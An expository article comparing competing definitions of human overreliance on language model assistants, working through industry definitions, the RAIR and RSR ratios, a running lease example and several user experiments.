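# Competing definitions of overreliance on language model assistants

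## What counts as relying on an AI system, and why language models strain the usual definition

Overreliance means relying on an AI system too much. The term comes from research on automated machinery such as autopilots, and researchers now apply it to language model assistants, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer written requests in ordinary prose. Most people who study or build these assistants agree that users can rely on them too much, but they disagree about what "too much" means. Some say a person has overrelied only if the answer they accepted was wrong. Others compare the AI with the person, asking whether the person could have done better alone, or whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, judged beforehand. Still others look at the person's reasons for accepting the answer, or at how things eventually turned out for them.

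The competing definitions often agree about a particular case. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system. Nearly any definition would count this as overreliance, because the decisions were fake, the lawyers had not made sure they existed, and the lawyers suffered for it. If the decisions had happened to be real and the lawyers had been just as careless, the definitions would no longer agree.

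### Reliance and trust

Relying on an AI system means using its output in one's own answer or action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes this from trust in a line that later work keeps repeating: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. They based the distinction on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

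Trust does not always determine whether people rely on a system. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge working with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience but still base the sentence on its prediction, either because there is no alternative or to shift some of the responsibility.

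Something like the judge's position seems to be common. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans reported using AI for research, while 76% thought they could trust the information it generates only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 27% must have been in both groups. Using AI for research doesn't always mean relying on its answers, though, since people can discard what they find. Some people also use AI because they have to. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, nearly a third of employed respondents said that their job requires AI.

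Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that an observer can record an act without asking anyone how they feel. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of overreliance in mouse clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. Reliance can also change without a change in trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it. Evidence that people trust an assistant therefore doesn't show that they overrely on it, and even a thoroughly sceptical user can overrely.

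### From autopilots to advisors

The terms for relying too much or too little on automation are older than chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people go wrong with automation. They used "misuse" to mean overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or can bias their decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation, and attributed it largely to false alarms. When a danger is rare, most alarms will be false even if the system is fairly good, and people learn to ignore them.

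Lee and See adopted the distinction between misuse and disuse and gave examples of each. In two cases of misuse, pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See called both kinds of failure inappropriate reliance and subtitled their review "designing for appropriate reliance". Their remedy was calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do.

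That advice concerns a system's general capability and gives no way to grade a single act of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues observe that Lee and See never explicitly define appropriate reliance. The gap hardly matters when a ship has run aground, but it matters a good deal in an experiment where somebody has to score several hundred small decisions.

The method for scoring them came from psychologists who study advice. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they wanted to fill a gap between research on groups, which mostly dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions, which left out interaction. The "judge", who has to make the decision, normally answers alone, then sees the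 advisor's answer, then gives a final one. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies, describes the typical laboratory version as a numerical estimate or a multiple-choice question, with advice from an anonymous stranger and a decision within minutes. AI researchers kept the procedure but replaced the stranger with a machine.

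Its great merit is the first answer. Suppose a doctor calls a scan benign after an AI system has called it benign. Without knowing what the doctor thought beforehand, nobody can tell whether the AI made any difference. If the doctor first said "malignant" and then switched, the reliance is plain to see. Schemmer and colleagues accordingly leave out every case in which person and AI agreed from the start, and they build on the remainder two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Where the answers are numbers, researchers can measure reliance by degree, with a quantity called the weight of advice:

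weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person guesses that a crowd numbers 400, hears 600 from the advisor and settles on 450, they have moved 50 of a possible 200. That is a weight of 0.25. Low weights like this are typical, and Treffenstädt counts people's tendency to discount advice in favour of their own opinion among the most robust findings in the field. The standard tool for studying overreliance was therefore developed in a field where researchers often worried that people took too little advice.

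### The usual definition and what it takes for granted

Treating an AI's output as advice leads fairly naturally to a definition of overreliance. Eckhardt and colleagues define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, underreliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Reports from Microsoft define overreliance in much the same way, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which studies how people search for information with conversational agents, still describes underreliance as rejecting correct AI predictions.

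Even this simple rule has two versions, which can give different counts. Suppose an AI system gives ten wrong answers, and a person ends up with the AI's answer on six of them. The person had already given the same wrong answer alone on four of those six and had first answered the other two correctly. Counting all agreement with wrong advice gives six cases of overreliance, while counting only changes from a right answer to a wrong one gives two. Eckhardt and colleagues list both practices and warn that findings may differ depending on which is used.

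Both versions make two assumptions, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, summarise as "binary correctness and a known ground truth". Binary correctness means that each output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Ground truth is the correct answer used to check an output. The person in the experiment usually does not have it, but the experimenter needs it to score the results. Experimenters can satisfy both assumptions by choosing a suitable task, such as sorting items that already carry correct labels. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on language models have tended to do this by asking people to judge whether factual statements are true or false.

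These assumptions are harder to keep outside the laboratory. A tenant who wants to move out might ask an assistant what to do and get this reply: "Your lease requires 60 days' notice, and an email to the landlord is enough. I would mention it in person first, to keep things friendly." If the lease does require 60 days' notice but also requires a signed letter, the reply contains a correct statement, an incorrect one, and a suggestion about manners that has no established right answer.

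A tenant who sends a signed letter 60 days ahead has used only the correct part of the reply. If a researcher marks the whole reply wrong because of the part about email, the tenant is counted as overreliant despite getting everything right. The researcher could instead split the reply into separate claims and grade each one. I think this preserves more of the usual definition than its critics allow, but the researcher then has to find out which claims the tenant took up, and the suggestion about manners stays ungraded however finely the reply is split. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the unit of reliance can be anything from a single token (a word or piece of a word) to a whole topic. A user may even agree with an assistant's argument but decline its recommendation.

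Health questions raise a further difficulty. According to Zhou and colleagues, people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify a chatbot's answers, and the decision that matters may be whether to ask a chatbot a particular question at all. People make that decision before there is any output, right or wrong.

### No single moment of acceptance

The tenant's conversation is also unlikely to stop after one reply. The tenant asks when the 60 days begin, then asks for a draft of the notice, then asks for a warmer tone. The assistant drafts the notice as an email because it has already said that an email will do. By the time the tenant sends it, the notice reflects the mistake, though the tenant never said yes to it and may never have thought about it. One could date the acceptance to the first reply, the request for a draft, or the sending. The tenant also has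 no independent first answer to compare with the assistant's, having asked before forming a view.

Records of real conversations do not settle whether users rely on an assistant's answers. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message, about five pairs per conversation, and had a language model classify the user's response. Among the 368,644 messages that responded to something checkable, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest were labelled "accepting", which in this study means only that the user carried on without a visible check or challenge. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the sampled labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the classifier missed.

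The "accepting" group is the difficult one for studying overreliance, because a tenant who confirmed the answer by checking the lease in another window can't be distinguished from one who never checked. A tenant who reads the reply, closes the chat and acts on it sends no further message, so that exchange is missing from the data, although it may be the clearest case of reliance.

Some of this trouble predates language models. Lee and See conceded that reliance on automation "is often a more graded process" than switching a machine on or off, but to keep their discussion manageable, they treated it as a simple choice. Language model assistants lack even the on/off switch that an autopilot has.

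### Four cases about a lease

Comparing definitions requires a simpler example than the tenant's full conversation. Here, the tenant has the lease to hand and asks an assistant a single question with one correct answer: how much notice does the lease require? In each of the following cases, the tenant accepts the assistant's answer and acts on it.

1. The assistant answers 60 days. The tenant reads the clause, which gives 60 days. The answer is right.
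2. The assistant answers 60 days. The tenant checks nothing. The clause gives 60 days, and the answer is right.
3. The assistant answers 60 days. The tenant reads the clause, which gives 60 days. But an amendment has raised the period to 90, and the tenant had no way of seeing it: an earlier tenant signed it and passed on the lease without it. The answer is wrong.
4. The assistant answers 30 days. The tenant checks nothing. The clause gives 60 days, so the answer is wrong by the plain text of the lease.

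The cases differ in process, meaning what the tenant read or checked before accepting the answer, and in output correctness, meaning whether the answer was right. They don't specify how reliable the assistant is on leases in general, or the user result (what finally happens to the tenant). For example, a landlord with a new occupant waiting might let the tenant of case 4 go early without charge. Definitions of overreliance differ mainly on case 2, where the tenant checked nothing and the answer was right, and case 3, where the tenant read the clause and the answer was wrong.

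## Overreliance as accepting incorrect output: the definitions in industry reviews

People overrely on AI, by the usual definition, when they accept incorrect output. Researchers at Microsoft have used this idea since 2022 in two literature reviews, two shorter reports and a guide for people who build products. All five concern incorrect output, but they attach different conditions to it, and some of those differences matter for cases like the tenant's. IBM and OpenAI also warn about overreliance, but their wording doesn't require the output to be wrong.

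### Microsoft's two reviews

Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers from several fields and wrote that overreliance "occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs." They connected the problem with human oversight because policymakers who want people to supervise AI systems are making users "the last line of defense against AI failures." From that point of view, it hardly matters why a user let an error through. In case 3, the tenant read the clause but could not see the amendment that had changed the notice period. The tenant still overrelied under the 2022 definition, because the tenant accepted a wrong answer.

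A sequel followed in March 2024, covering about 50 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, gave a longer definition, for which they cite the 2022 review. Users overrely, they wrote, when they underestimate their own performance or overestimate the system's, "leading them to accept incorrect outputs". This has two parts: a misjudgement, and an incorrect output that the user accepts because of it. The same report also contains a table in which the incorrect output is enough:

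| | User accepts output | User rejects output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is incorrect** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

The tenant in case 3 overrelied according to the table, but this is doubtful under the prose definition. The tenant did not underestimate their own ability to read a lease, and did not simply take the assistant's word. If anything, they were too confident in their own reading, a mistake the definition doesn't cover.

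The part about misjudgement makes a real difference only if it concerns how well the system performs in general. If believing a wrong answer were enough to count as overestimating the assistant, the tenant would have done so, but so would anyone who sincerely accepts a wrong answer, and the part about misjudgement would add almost nothing. If it does concern general performance, it also affects case 4, where the tenant checked nothing and the answer was wrong. Suppose this tenant knows that the assistant gets about one lease question in twenty wrong, and decides that reading the lease isn't worth the trouble. The tenant has been lazy and unlucky but has not misjudged how well the assistant performs, so this is overreliance according to the table but not according to the prose.

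Passi and colleagues may have meant the misjudgement to explain how overreliance arises, and the table to count it. The table is easier to use because an experimenter can fill it in without knowing what anyone believed.

They also question the table. They point out that most studies assume that output is either correct or incorrect and that the ground truth is known, and that both assumptions often fail for generative AI. They conclude that grading reliance by correctness "remains ineffective for GenAI" and suggest that it may be better to ask whether one would have expected the AI to outperform the user (strategy-graded reliance).

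Passi and colleagues still keep the definition. Their report opens with it, and some of the evidence on remedies depends on it. For instance, they recommend giving users background information, citing an experiment by Goyal and colleagues that judged reliance by whether the output was correct. Participants who saw such information agreed with incorrect outputs 47% of the time, compared with 61% for participants who did not. The report also offers a simpler test, by which reliance is appropriate if a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. This test can rate a set of decisions but can't classify a single one, such as the tenant's in case 3.

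"Ineffective" seems too strong, because Goyal and colleagues got an informative result using only questions with known answers. If an output is partly right, researchers can often split it into claims and judge each one, as with the tenant's first reply. If nobody can say what the right answer is, asking about expected performance doesn't remove the difficulty, because that expectation depends on someone having marked earlier outputs right or wrong.

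### When the output is incomplete

The next change came in Vorvoreanu's talk *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI* (2024), which described overreliance as accepting outputs "when they are incorrect or incomplete". Vorvoreanu was leading a group of researchers and product builders from across Microsoft. Many products carry a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, and people seem to have learned this. But the notice doesn't warn them that something important may be missing, and fluent writing makes gaps hard to spot.

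The two 2025 reports focused more on remedies. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) called overreliance "a complex phenomenon" and referred readers to the earlier reviews for an explanation. It set three goals for designers and warned that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of questions for product teams.

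Microsoft's guide, *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, uses the wording from the talk. Users overrely when they accept "incorrect or incomplete AI outputs", typically because the system's design makes errors difficult to spot. The cause is therefore usually the product, rather than the user's misjudgement as in the 2024 definition. The word "typically" means that overreliance doesn't require poor design, so the tenant in case 3 still overrelied. But poor design doesn't explain why the tenant missed the error, because a missing document hid it and a clearer screen would hardly have revealed it.

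Adding "incomplete" widens the definition considerably. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a tenant that the lease requires 60 days' notice but leaves out that the notice must be a signed letter. A tenant who accepts this answer has relied correctly under the 2024 table but has overrelied under the guide's wording. Since almost any answer leaves something out, applying the guide's definition requires deciding which omissions count.

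The guide makes this easier by covering only products that draw on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. A product team can then compare the output with the source and list what is missing. It is less clear what users should do. Microsoft still describes appropriate reliance in the guide as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, which does not clearly cover an answer that is correct but incomplete. A sensible user would probably keep the answer and ask for the rest.

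### IBM and OpenAI

IBM's Risk Atlas is a catalogue of AI risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the catalogue is meant to provide a shared vocabulary, and that companies use it to work out which risks they need to manage when they are considering AI. The catalogue's entry *Over- or under-reliance risk for AI* defines overreliance as trusting a model too much and accepting its output when that output is "likely incorrect".

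This wording requires only a probable error, not an actual one, and the probability depends on whose information counts. Given what the tenant in case 3 knew, 60 days was very likely the right answer, so accepting it was not overreliance, but someone who has seen the amendment would know the answer is wrong. The standard is also lenient if "likely" means "more likely than not". If an assistant gets 30% of lease questions wrong, each answer is still likely correct, so a tenant could accept all of them unchecked without overrelying in IBM's sense.

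IBM also describes reliance as a measure of how much a person trusts an output, which merges trust, an attitude, with reliance, an act. Microsoft comes close to doing the same on its web page on appropriate reliance, where it defines overreliance as "over-trusting AI outputs and accepting them even when they are incorrect".

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a document about the model's risks and testing, describes overreliance as trusting and depending on the model too much, "potentially leading to unnoticed mistakes" and too little oversight. The word "potentially" means that overreliance can occur without mistakes. OpenAI gives the examples of users who stop watching for errors and users who consult the model in fields they don't know. It adds that people who depend on a model may lose skills or fail to develop new ones, which could happen even if the model were always right.

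OpenAI's wording can give the opposite result from Microsoft's table on the two disputed lease cases. The tenant in case 3 read the clause and does not seem to have trusted the assistant too much. The tenant in case 2 happened to get a right answer but checked nothing, and excessive trust may well be the reason.

OpenAI also predicted that overreliance would probably increase as models became more capable, because users would challenge them less. If overreliance means accepting incorrect output, the prediction's accuracy may depend on whether one measures the share of wrong answers that users accept or the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while the share of its errors that users accept rises from 50% to 80%, overreliance increases by the first measure but falls by the second, from 10 to 4 in every 100 answers.

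Since then, OpenAI has used "reliance" in ways less tied to error. AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) quotes the company's report on GPT-4o, a model that could speak aloud. OpenAI warned there that a model which completes tasks and remembers personal details creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence", and it observed some users forming an emotional relationship with the model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* introduced a test for "emotional reliance", and by the *GPT-5.1 system card* such tests were part of the company's safety review before release. They check whether a model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment, which can develop even if the assistant never makes a factual mistake.

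### Overreliance as a score for a model

Definitions based on incorrect output can also produce a score for a model. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, looked at answers that a model words with great confidence, such as "I am 100% sure it is". They calculated:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

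Rathi and colleagues measured how often confident answers are wrong by giving 7,494 multiple-choice questions to three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and the models answered them in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers prompted the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Crowdworkers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers trained classifiers on those ratings to rate Llama's phrases.

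To find out how often people rely on confident wording, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and the participant chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They left Mandarin out of this part because the models rarely expressed doubt in it.

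| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

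In English, the risk is more than three times as high for the smallest model as for GPT-4o. The calculation uses the same reliance rate, 66.3%, for every model, so the difference comes entirely from how often each model was confidently wrong. A developer could therefore lower a model's risk score by making it more accurate, without any user becoming more careful.

The Japanese results show why it is still worth measuring people's reliance as well as models' wording. Participants relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones at every level of expressed certainty, so hedging did less to discourage them from relying on a reply. A study of wording alone would have missed this and might have concluded that Japanese speakers were safer, because 59% of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese expressed weak certainty.

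However, the percentages are not good estimates of how many people a model misleads. Participants saw only the first few words of a reply, not the answer, so nobody in the experiment accepted an incorrect output. Some might have changed their minds on seeing an answer they knew was absurd. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and it combines error rates from one set of questions with reliance rates from another. Rathi and colleagues chose hard trivia so that participants would rely on the model. They also note that models seldom express certainty or doubt unless prompted, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. The table therefore omits the risk from plain statements.

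### Why the definition has lasted

Defining overreliance as accepting incorrect output is appealing largely because it makes overreliance easy to count. Researchers need a correct answer and a record of what the person accepted, without having to find out what the person believed or how carefully they read. Two researchers with the same records should reach the same total.

This definition also focuses attention on the cases most likely to cause harm. Microsoft gives the example of doctors accepting incorrect outputs, which can lead to severe harm. When a doctor carelessly accepts a correct diagnosis, the patient still gets the right treatment, at least on that occasion.

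The definition also suits product teams because they can act on it without knowing what users were thinking. The guide tells them to ask what kinds of mistakes their system makes, how often, how hard the mistakes are to notice, what harm could follow and which users are most exposed. It suggests imagining headlines such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." For this purpose, counting case 3 as overreliance is reasonable, since a company would want to know that the tenant acted on a wrong answer. But the word "overreliance" sounds like a criticism of the user, and the tenant did nothing wrong.

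The count is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Cases 3 and 4 each add one to the total, but a reminder to read the lease would help only the tenant in case 4. Case 2 adds nothing, although that tenant was just as careless as the one in case 4 and could use the same reminder. The guide goes beyond its own definition when it recommends testing whether users understand the need to review AI responses. That test concerns the users' process, so teams can run it even when every response is correct.

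The definition remains standard in 2026. *The Decision to Verify* uses the corresponding definition of underreliance, and Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe overreliance as "accepting or following incorrect AI recommendations". In their experiment, 208 crowdworkers each assessed eight claims with help from an AI system that predicted whether each claim was true. The researchers varied whether the prediction was correct, how certain the system was and what kind of explanation it gave. Participants could also open the documents the prediction was based on, and they overwhelmingly named these as the most useful source of information, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

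Early trials of this experiment showed how hard it can be to obtain a clear acceptance or rejection. At first, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Under Microsoft's table, a participant who chooses more research when the prediction is correct has rejected a correct output and so has underrelied. That seems harsh if the documents contained little evidence and the participant had only the allotted five minutes.

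Some researchers extend the definition beyond factual errors. Liao's lecture slides, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, use the same four cells but label the outputs "good" and "bad". This covers tasks such as drafting a polite email, though someone must decide which drafts are good. Ibrahim and colleagues include "inappropriately delegating decisions" alongside accepting incorrect outputs, and Warren and colleagues also mention delegation when they give the typical definition. Delegation can be inappropriate even if the AI decides correctly, so including it introduces an unstated standard other than correctness.

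Warren and colleagues illustrate the typical definition with a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. This doctor is both mistaken and careless, but the part of the definition about incorrect output requires only the mistake. A doctor who checked the symptoms thoroughly and still accepted the wrong diagnosis would also meet that requirement, but would be a much less convincing example of overreliance.

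## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

By the usual definition, a doctor who accepts an incorrect diagnosis from an AI system has overrelied, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major difference, especially ethically, whether incorrect advice led someone to a wrong decision or the person could not have solved the problem anyway. They give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it because of an AI system's advice. They define overreliance as switching from a correct initial answer to the AI's incorrect one.

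### Four of eight combinations

Schemmer and colleagues use the judge-advisor setup to find out what someone would have done without the AI. The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations.

Suppose a person answers 100 true-or-false questions, then sees an AI's answers and can change their own. The person's first answers are right on 60 questions, and the AI's are right on 80. Both are right on 50, only the AI on 30, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. The person switches to the AI's answer on 24 of the 30 questions that only the AI got right. Of the 10 that only the person got right, the person keeps the right answer on 4 and switches to the AI's wrong answer on 6. The person changes nothing where the two agreed.

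| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Schemmer and colleagues' term | Questions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | (left out) | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | (left out) | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | (left out) | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | (left out) | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance, or underreliance | 6 |
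| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance, or overreliance | 6 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, for two reasons. When all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. When the final answer differs from both earlier ones, the person followed neither the AI nor their own first judgement. The person might still reach the right answer that way, perhaps because the AI's reply prompted them to reconsider, but Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration rather than reliance.

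In the other four combinations, the person has to choose between two conflicting answers, so the record shows which one they relied on.

### The two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues turn these four kinds of case into two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases of correct AI reliance / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases of correct self-reliance / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

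In the example, RAIR is 24/30, or 0.80, and RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. The rate of overreliance is 1 − RSR, which is 0.60 because the person gave up 6 of the 10 right answers that the AI contradicted. The rate of underreliance is 1 − RAIR, which is 0.20.

Schemmer and colleagues call the two ratios together the appropriateness of reliance. They plot it as a point, with RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical. The ideal is the top right corner, where both ratios are 1, but they doubt that anyone will reach it because some AI errors follow no pattern people could detect. Someone who always takes the AI's answer is at the bottom right, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never takes it is at the top left.

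People on the diagonal between those two corners switch to the AI's answer equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, so they are not telling good advice from bad. They move along the diagonal by becoming more or less willing to switch, and move above it only by getting better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The person in the example switches 80% of the time when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong, which puts them somewhat above the diagonal.

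Schemmer and colleagues reserve the phrase "appropriate reliance" for a target that a person either reaches or misses: the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone. The person in the example finishes with 78 right answers, which beats their own 60 but not the AI's 80. They rescued 4 answers that the AI had wrong and lost 6 that it had right. In general, a person improves on the AI only if

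RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

provided that nothing changes where the two agreed. Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 6.

By this measure, someone can overrely more and get better results. If the person in the example had accepted every answer from the AI, they would have finished with 80 right instead of 78, but their rate of overreliance would have risen from 60% to 100%. Passi and colleagues cite a proposal by Fok and Weld (2023) that avoids this problem by judging reliance on the AI's expected performance rather than on its performance in each case.

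### The same answers under other definitions

The usual definition puts the same person's overreliance at 80%, compared with 60% by Schemmer and colleagues' definition. The AI gave 20 wrong answers, and the person ended up with 16 of them, including 10 they had shared from the start and 6 they switched to. A company that wants to know how many of an AI system's errors get past its staff needs the 80% figure. But the 10 shared errors would have happened without the AI, so the 60% figure is a better guide to whether the AI is misleading people.

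Authors who borrow the measure can miss this difference. In their 2024 report for Microsoft, Passi and colleagues cite Schemmer and colleagues for the idea that appropriate reliance consists of correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance. But they measure correct AI reliance as the percentage of correct AI outputs the user agrees with, including those where the user already had the right answer. The person in the example already had 50 of the AI's 80 correct answers and switched to another 24, so they would score 92.5% on this measure, compared with a RAIR of 80%.

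This change brings back the cases of agreement that Schemmer and colleagues left out, but it also makes the result depend on how easy the questions are. If the person and the AI had both been right on 500 questions instead of 50, agreement with correct output would rise to almost 99%, even though the person would be no better at recognising when to switch. RAIR would still be 80%.

Passi and colleagues make a similar change to correct self-reliance, which they measure as disagreement with incorrect outputs. The person disagreed with only 4 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so the figure falls from 40% to 20%. Their version has a practical advantage because researchers can measure agreement without asking anyone for a first answer. But it measures only agreement, so readers who compare it with someone else's RAIR will be misled.

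### The lease cases

The tenant gives no first answer in any of the four lease cases, so the ratios cannot classify them. Suppose someone asks the tenant to guess the notice period before the assistant replies.

In cases 1 and 2, the assistant correctly answers 60 days. Accepting this answer is not overreliance, whatever the tenant guessed. It doesn't matter that one tenant read the clause and the other checked nothing.

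In case 4, the assistant answers 30 days, the lease requires 60, and the tenant checks nothing. On this definition, a tenant who first guessed 60 has overrelied, but one who first guessed 30 or 45 has not, because they had no right answer to give up. These tenants were equally careless, and each could have found the right answer by reading one clause of the lease. But the ratios are based on people's first answers, not on what they could have found out with some effort.

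In case 3, a hidden amendment has raised the period to 90 days. A tenant who reads the clause before asking will first answer 60 days, and the assistant then gives the same wrong answer. The two measures exclude this case, so the careful tenant is not counted as overreliant, as they would be under Microsoft's table. But if the tenant had first guessed 90 days, perhaps remembering a previous flat, and then read the clause and accepted 60, this would count as overreliance, even though the tenant had replaced a lucky guess with a well-supported answer.

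### Schemmer and colleagues' experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios in an online experiment with 200 participants, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some written by crowdworkers to deceive. They first classified each review alone, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. Half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most affected the verdict. The system was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They told participants roughly how the system worked but not how accurate it was. Participants were paid a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

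| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised relative AI reliance (RAIR) by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance (RSR) fell slightly, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Neither group reached appropriate reliance, because neither was significantly more accurate with advice than alone.

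Participants in the advice-only group switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in about 28% of the cases where the reverse was true. These similar rates put the group almost exactly on the diagonal and suggest that participants hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people were largely able to recognise wrong advice, but it was high mainly because participants seldom changed their answers. With explanations, the two rates were 39% and 31%, which is at least some sign that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

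This is a good reason to report both ratios. Measuring only overreliance would have shown a low rate of 28% in the first group but missed that its members got little benefit from the advice. The results on trust also support reporting both. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to switch but no better at judging when to do so.

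### A test with language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted the ratios to advice from a language model. Their 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice at random from a prepared set, so participants saw good and bad advice about equally often.

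One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw it with red and pink highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty. The last group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer.

Bo and colleagues call their version of RAIR "relative LLM reliance". They also divide it by the rate of overreliance to get an "appropriate reliance ratio", which is 1 for anyone on the diagonal and higher for people who discriminate. The results for the LSAT questions were:

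| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative LLM reliance | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

All three interventions raised relative self-reliance (RSR), so each would count as a success if overreliance were the only measure. But highlighting and the unstated answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, though the falls in relative LLM reliance were not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

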